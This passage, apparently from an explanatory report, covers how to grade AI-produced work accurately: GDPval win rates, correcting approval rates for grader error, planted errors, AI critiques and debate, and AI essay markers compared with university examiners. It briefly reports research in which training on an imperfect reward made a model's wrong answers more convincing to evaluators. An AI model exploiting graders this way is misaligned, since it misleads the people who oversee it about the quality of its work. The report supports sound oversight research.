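agreement = 1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|

If one grader picks a winner and another calls a tie, that counts as half an agreement. Graders are also more likely to agree by chance when a model nearly always loses. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who picked winners at random at that rate would agree about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for two evenly matched competitors. The paper reports that agreement was highest for the weakest models, so the average probably overstates how well graders agreed about the strongest ones.

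Other experts re-examined comparisons that GPT-5 had lost to professionals. Their most common verdict was that GPT-5's work was acceptable but not as good as the professional's. In 23% of their ratings, they thought GPT-5's work was better. They rated about 29% of the losing work as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or advised someone to commit fraud.

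This check covered only GPT-5's losses, so it would not have caught a serious error that the first grader missed in winning work. The 3% therefore doesn't estimate how often GPT-5's work contained a catastrophic error.

### What the newer scores mean

Scores have risen quickly since then. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5, it reported that the model won or tied 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

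A more recent ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, uses the same tasks but gives models Elo ratings. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares the work in pairs to produce these ratings. They don't measure the percentage of tasks on which a model matches a human expert. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error were about 25 points either way, so any of the three could be the best.

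A win on the original GDPval is much better evidence of useful work than a vote on Chatbot Arena. GDPval's expert graders read the request and the source files, usually spent more than an hour on each comparison, and explained their choices. But they judged which piece of work was better, not whether either was correct. A report with a wrong figure can deserve to win if the professional's report has a worse mistake, but it can also win because it looks better and the grader didn't notice the error.

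An employer therefore can't tell from a high win rate how often the work will contain a serious error. Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, checks each document against its sources. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

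## How can evaluators judge AI-influenced work more accurately?

Evaluators can judge AI-influenced work more accurately by checking its facts separately from its overall quality and by measuring how often their graders pass wrong answers. Evaluators can then use those error rates to correct the raw approval rate. AI systems can help graders find faults, but they also report some that don't exist, and recent studies give little support for letting them mark essays without a human grader.

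Researchers have mostly tested the steps of a careful grading procedure one at a time, so the evidence for some steps is much stronger than for others.

### Correctness first, then quality

The first step is to write down what counts as correct before anyone reads the work. For a market report, that might mean using the right sales figures and citing real sources. Evaluators should score presentation separately, because in the consulting experiment at BCG, only the separate correctness score revealed the harm from using GPT-4. They also need to decide in advance which errors are serious enough to fail the whole piece. A wrong drug dose probably is, unlike a misspelt name.

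Graders should then check individual claims, and record a verdict on each, before they form a general opinion of the work and give it an overall grade. No experiment described so far tested this order directly, but there is some evidence that style matters less when an answer is clearly right or wrong. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 good answers to maths, programming and essay questions. They made three more versions of each, one with grammar errors, one with informal wording and one with non-native phrasing. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded every version out of 10, with instructions to ignore style. Informal wording lowered the essay grades by 1.9 points with one model and 1.2 with the other, but the maths and programming grades hardly changed.

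That experiment used AI graders and only 20 essay questions. The researchers themselves judged that the rewrites kept the same content, though a casual rewrite can make an argument less precise. The contrast between subjects is still a reason to break work into claims a grader can check.

### Planted errors, time and sources

Evaluators can measure how often graders miss errors by putting errors of the kind they expect into correct answers, mixing these altered answers into the work to be graded, and counting how many the graders pass. If graders pass 24 of 40, their false positive rate is about 60%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The test also needs answers known to be right, because a grader who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

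Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own mistakes, so it is better to include real model errors that experts have confirmed. Graders who see an unusual number of errors may also become more alert than they normally are, which is a problem for measurement but could be useful in training. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people rejected far more wrong answers when they received payment and immediate feedback. Planted errors would let evaluators give graders the same kind of feedback.

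Graders also need access to sources and enough time to check the work. The evidence for this is indirect. Wen and colleagues didn't test longer time limits, and in the experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta, the people who did better after opening links had chosen to open them, so the links may not be why they did better. Recording which sources graders open would at least show whether they used the time to check.

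### Hiding the author and evening out the style

Graders shouldn't know who or what produced the work, since an AI label can greatly change their preferences. Removing names doesn't always hide the author, so evaluators should ask graders to guess who or what produced the work and check whether they do better than chance. Evaluators should ask this after the grading is finished, because the question makes people think about AI.

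Length can reveal whether a person or an AI wrote a text. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a May 2026 report from a research project led by the University of Cambridge, compared human markers' feedback on students' work with AI feedback, which was three to eight times longer. When the researchers made the lengths equal, staff and students in focus groups found it difficult to tell the two apart.

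A more thorough method is to rewrite all the texts in a common style. In a small test by Si and colleagues, this kept experts from recognising AI-generated research proposals. Rewriting can correct or introduce mistakes, so someone should compare a sample with the originals. If presentation is part of the job, as with slides for a client, graders can score the original version separately.

Graders should also work without seeing one another's verdicts or an AI's. Teachers who saw a wrong suggested mark only partly corrected it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its own labelling form showed people an AI judge's verdict, which pulled their labels towards it.

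### Agreement and outcomes

Reports of human grades should say how often graders agreed and how often they would have agreed by chance. Even professional graders can differ widely. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on a UK psychology degree, in which the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 for compulsory units. A single grade is unreliable when agreement is low, and graders who agree can still be wrong.

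Where possible, evaluators should judge work by what happens when someone uses it. They can run a program, test a research idea or follow up a diagnosis. The AI research ideas that reviewers preferred on paper lost their lead once people carried them out. Testing work this way is expensive, but evaluators can do it for a random sample and use the results to check the grades.

### Correcting an approval rate

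Graders approve some right answers and some wrong ones. If the evaluator knows how often they do each, the approval rate reveals how much of the work is correct:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The observed rate is the share of all answers that graders approve, and the true positive rate is the share of correct answers that they approve. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

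Suppose graders approve 70% of an old model's answers and 78% of a new model's. They approve 90% of right answers from either model. But the new model's wrong answers are more convincing, so graders approve 60% of them, compared with 40% of the old model's.

| Out of 100 answers | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Right answers approved | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong answers approved | 16 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
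| All answers approved | 70 | 78 |

The formula recovers the share of right answers from the approval rates:

old model: (70 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40) = 60%

new model: (78 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 60%

The new model is no more accurate, and the whole 8-point rise comes from wrong answers that graders failed to catch. An evaluator who reused the old model's false positive rate would calculate

(78 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40) = 76%

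and report a 16-point improvement. In this case, correcting with the wrong error rate is worse than not correcting at all.

### Why each model needs its own error rates

Measuring error rates again for each model takes a lot of work, because someone has to establish the right verdict on a new set of answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction can still work on a different set of answers if the grader's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. That condition fails if graders pass polished wrong answers more often than rough ones. It failed in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, where training a model on an imperfect reward led evaluators to accept a larger share of its wrong answers.

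*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly borrowed error rates can mislead. Two AI judges marked answers to biology questions from two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The table shows how far ahead or behind each method placed Gemma 3.

| Method | First judge (Mistral Large) | Second judge (Gemma 4) |
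|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 points behind | 11.5 points behind |
| Same error rates for both models | 33.0 points behind | 21.8 points behind |
| Separate error rates for each model | 0.2 points behind | 6.6 points behind |

Correcting with shared error rates made the mistake about 2.2 times as large with the first judge and 1.6 times as large with the second, and the confidence intervals wrongly ruled out a lead for Gemma 3. With separate error rates, the intervals no longer ruled out a lead, but they were too wide to show whether Gemma 3 was ahead or behind. With the first judge, for example, the 95% confidence interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead.

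The main problem was that the judges could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. They marked its right answers as correct only 9 and 18 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. The formula divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies every measurement error. A newer method did better. It starts from the share of right answers in the checked sample and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust that share. It correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

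These judges were AI systems, but the arithmetic is the same for people.

### How certain the corrected rate is

A corrected rate is much less precise than a raw one. Suppose graders judge 1,000 answers from each model in the earlier example, and the evaluator estimates the graders' error rates from 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The new model's raw approval rate of 78% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. Using Lee and colleagues' approximation, its corrected rate of 60% has a margin of about 19 points, and the old model's corrected rate has a margin of about 12. They suggest starting with a small pilot sample, then checking more of whichever answers, right or wrong, add most to the uncertainty.

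The correction works well when the AI judge is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to find similar pairs of comments in reviews of scientific papers. In a checked sample, the judge recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched only 3 of the 94 others. With these error rates, the correction changes an observed rate of 10% to about 8%. It assumes that the judge was as accurate on all 65,704 pairs as it was on the sample.

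The formula can give impossible or very imprecise results when few answers have been checked. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge's error rate for one film catalogue rested partly on three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the corrected difference between two experimental conditions could have been anything from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, so even its direction was uncertain. Checking more answers would narrow that range, but it wouldn't show that the checked answers resemble the rest.

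### Critiques and debates

Graders may catch more errors if an AI system points out possible faults. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of answers in a summarisation task. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. The critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

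OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) applied the idea to code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and described each one, and the researchers used these bugs for training and testing. OpenAI reported that people reviewing code with CriticGPT outperformed people without it 60% of the time. CriticGPT found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT found about as many real bugs as it found alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

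Critiques that invent faults can persuade a grader to reject a right answer. Suppose critiques lower the false positive rate from 60% to 40% but also lower the true positive rate from 90% to 80%. The graders reject twice as many right answers as before, yet they are better at telling right from wrong, because the gap between the two rates has grown from 30 points to 40. An evaluator who introduces critiques therefore has to measure both rates again.

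A critique gives only one side, and a grader may not know enough to dispute it. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 by asking judges questions about long stories they couldn't read. The debaters could read the stories and quote from them, and the system checked the quotations against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

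The debate format suited the task because one of the two answers was always right and the quotations were certain to be real. Debate would help less if both answers were wrong or if the debaters could invent evidence. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on disputed factual claims, including claims about COVID-19, and found that people judged them more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one. This is encouraging because people often hold firm opinions on such claims, but it doesn't show that debate would help experts grade long professional documents.

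### AI graders and ordinary people

AI graders are cheap and fast enough to mark every answer. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared them with non-experts in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Three administrative assistants graded school essays, and three research assistants graded biology answers. The researchers treated experts' scores as correct.

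GPT-4.1's average error was smaller than the assistants' by about 3% of the scale on the essays and 1.5% on the biology answers, though the biology difference could be chance. The AI grader used less than a thousandth as much time and money. Each comparison included only three people, so the results are weak evidence about nonexperts in general. They also don't show that AI can replace experts, because the report doesn't compare the AI's errors with how much experts differ from each other.

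Dev and colleagues also tested five ways of instructing the AI grader. The simplest, a single prompt with the whole rubric, generally did best. Splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria raised GPT-4.1's average error from 9.8% to 23.5% of the scale when it judged whether other models had complied with harmful requests.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the advice to score claims separately, because the sub-criteria mostly divided up a general judgement and did not list facts to check. For the biology answers, the researchers also asked about each required item in turn. This lowered the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4.1's error rose from 12.0% to 14.4%, but that difference could be chance. Evaluators should therefore test an item-by-item checklist with the grader they intend to use.

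### AI graders and university examiners

University essays are a harder test. Corsi and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments that examiners at three UK universities had already marked. They tried 27 prompts per model on a fifth of the assignments, then used each model's best prompt on the other 608. The table compares the examiners' marks with a weighted average of the three models' marks.

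| University | Same degree class | Average difference, out of 100 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 marks | 0.68 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 marks | 0.48 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 marks | 0.39 |

The Cambridge correlation is within the range earlier research found between human markers. The Nottingham figure is at the bottom of that range, and the Manchester Metropolitan figure is below it. An evaluator who had tested the models only at Cambridge would have been much too optimistic.

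All three models gave marks close to the middle of the scale. Work that examiners marked below 50 received about 12 marks too many on average, and first-class work (70 or above) received about 12 too few. A 10-mark difference between two assignments shrank to between 2.5 and 3 marks.

Some shrinkage is normal when marks are uncertain. An examiner's very low mark may have been harsh, so a second examiner would tend to give a higher one. If two examiners use the same range of marks and their marks correlate at between 0.47 and 0.93, a 10-mark difference in the first examiner's marks would shrink, on average, to between 4.7 and 9.3 marks in the second's. The models shrank differences much further. The researchers' method may have contributed, because they chose the prompts with the smallest squared errors, and an uncertain marker can keep those errors small by staying near the middle. But telling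 the models to avoid middling marks didn't make any of them more accurate.

Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a study of 50 bioscience essays, in which two versions of ChatGPT marked weak essays up and strong ones down. The AI's average marks in that study were usually higher than the human ones, whereas AI gave the psychology assignments lower average marks than humans did. Evaluators therefore can't correct AI marks by adding or subtracting a fixed amount that worked elsewhere.

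### Length, vocabulary and shared mistakes

The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, a summary of the May report, describes the AI models as oversensitive to length, vocabulary and complex sentences. But the full paper, published in October, shows that length and range of vocabulary also predicted the examiners' marks. The strongest predictor of both sets of marks was a group of features that mainly measured length. An equal increase in it was worth slightly more marks from the examiners (0.98) than from the models (0.84). The models' marks were much less spread out, though, so 0.84 marks made more difference to an assignment's position.

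Sentence complexity, by contrast, predicted the models' marks but not the examiners'. Together, the measured writing features and the student's university explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' combined marks and 11.1% of the variation in the examiners'. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the models rewarded complex sentences for their own sake. The essay experiment by Jadhav and colleagues is better evidence that style can affect AI marks directly, though it used older models.

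Using several AI graders doesn't solve the problem. All three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of the assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. Their average was no more accurate than the best single model at any of the universities. The models agreed with one another most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they matched the examiners least well.

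OpRaise suggests using AI for a second mark and reviewing the work if the two marks differ widely. That could catch human mistakes, but a fixed threshold would work badly. With a limit of 10 marks, the average first-class assignment would go to review even if the examiner was right. Flagging differences that are unusually large for work at that level would make more sense. The examiner should also finish marking before seeing the AI's mark.

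### When nobody knows the right answer

The university studies measured how closely AI marks matched human ones, but an examiner's mark can be wrong. Measuring a false positive rate requires knowing which answers are actually wrong. Human graders face the same problem when they assess work that nobody can check, such as a long-range forecast or an answer at the edge of what experts know.

An evaluator can learn very little about accuracy from an approval rate without knowing how often graders approve right and wrong answers. Suppose graders approve 78% of all answers, and the evaluator knows only that they approve 90% of the right ones. The share of right answers could then be anywhere from zero, if graders approve 78% of wrong answers, to about 87%, if they approve no wrong answers.

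An AI judge that reports no faults may have missed some. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known types of fault. According to the paper, a report of no faults from such a judge can't put any upper limit on the true number without independent human checks.

Evaluators can measure how often graders make mistakes on similar questions with known answers and assume the rate carries over. They can also plant errors in the work, but only the kinds they have thought of. Both methods may underestimate how often graders miss the mistakes of a model that knows more than they do. For some work, the answer eventually becomes available, for example when a forecast date passes or a company tries a plan. Evaluators who keep the original grades can then work out how often their graders were wrong,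 although by then they may be grading a different model.
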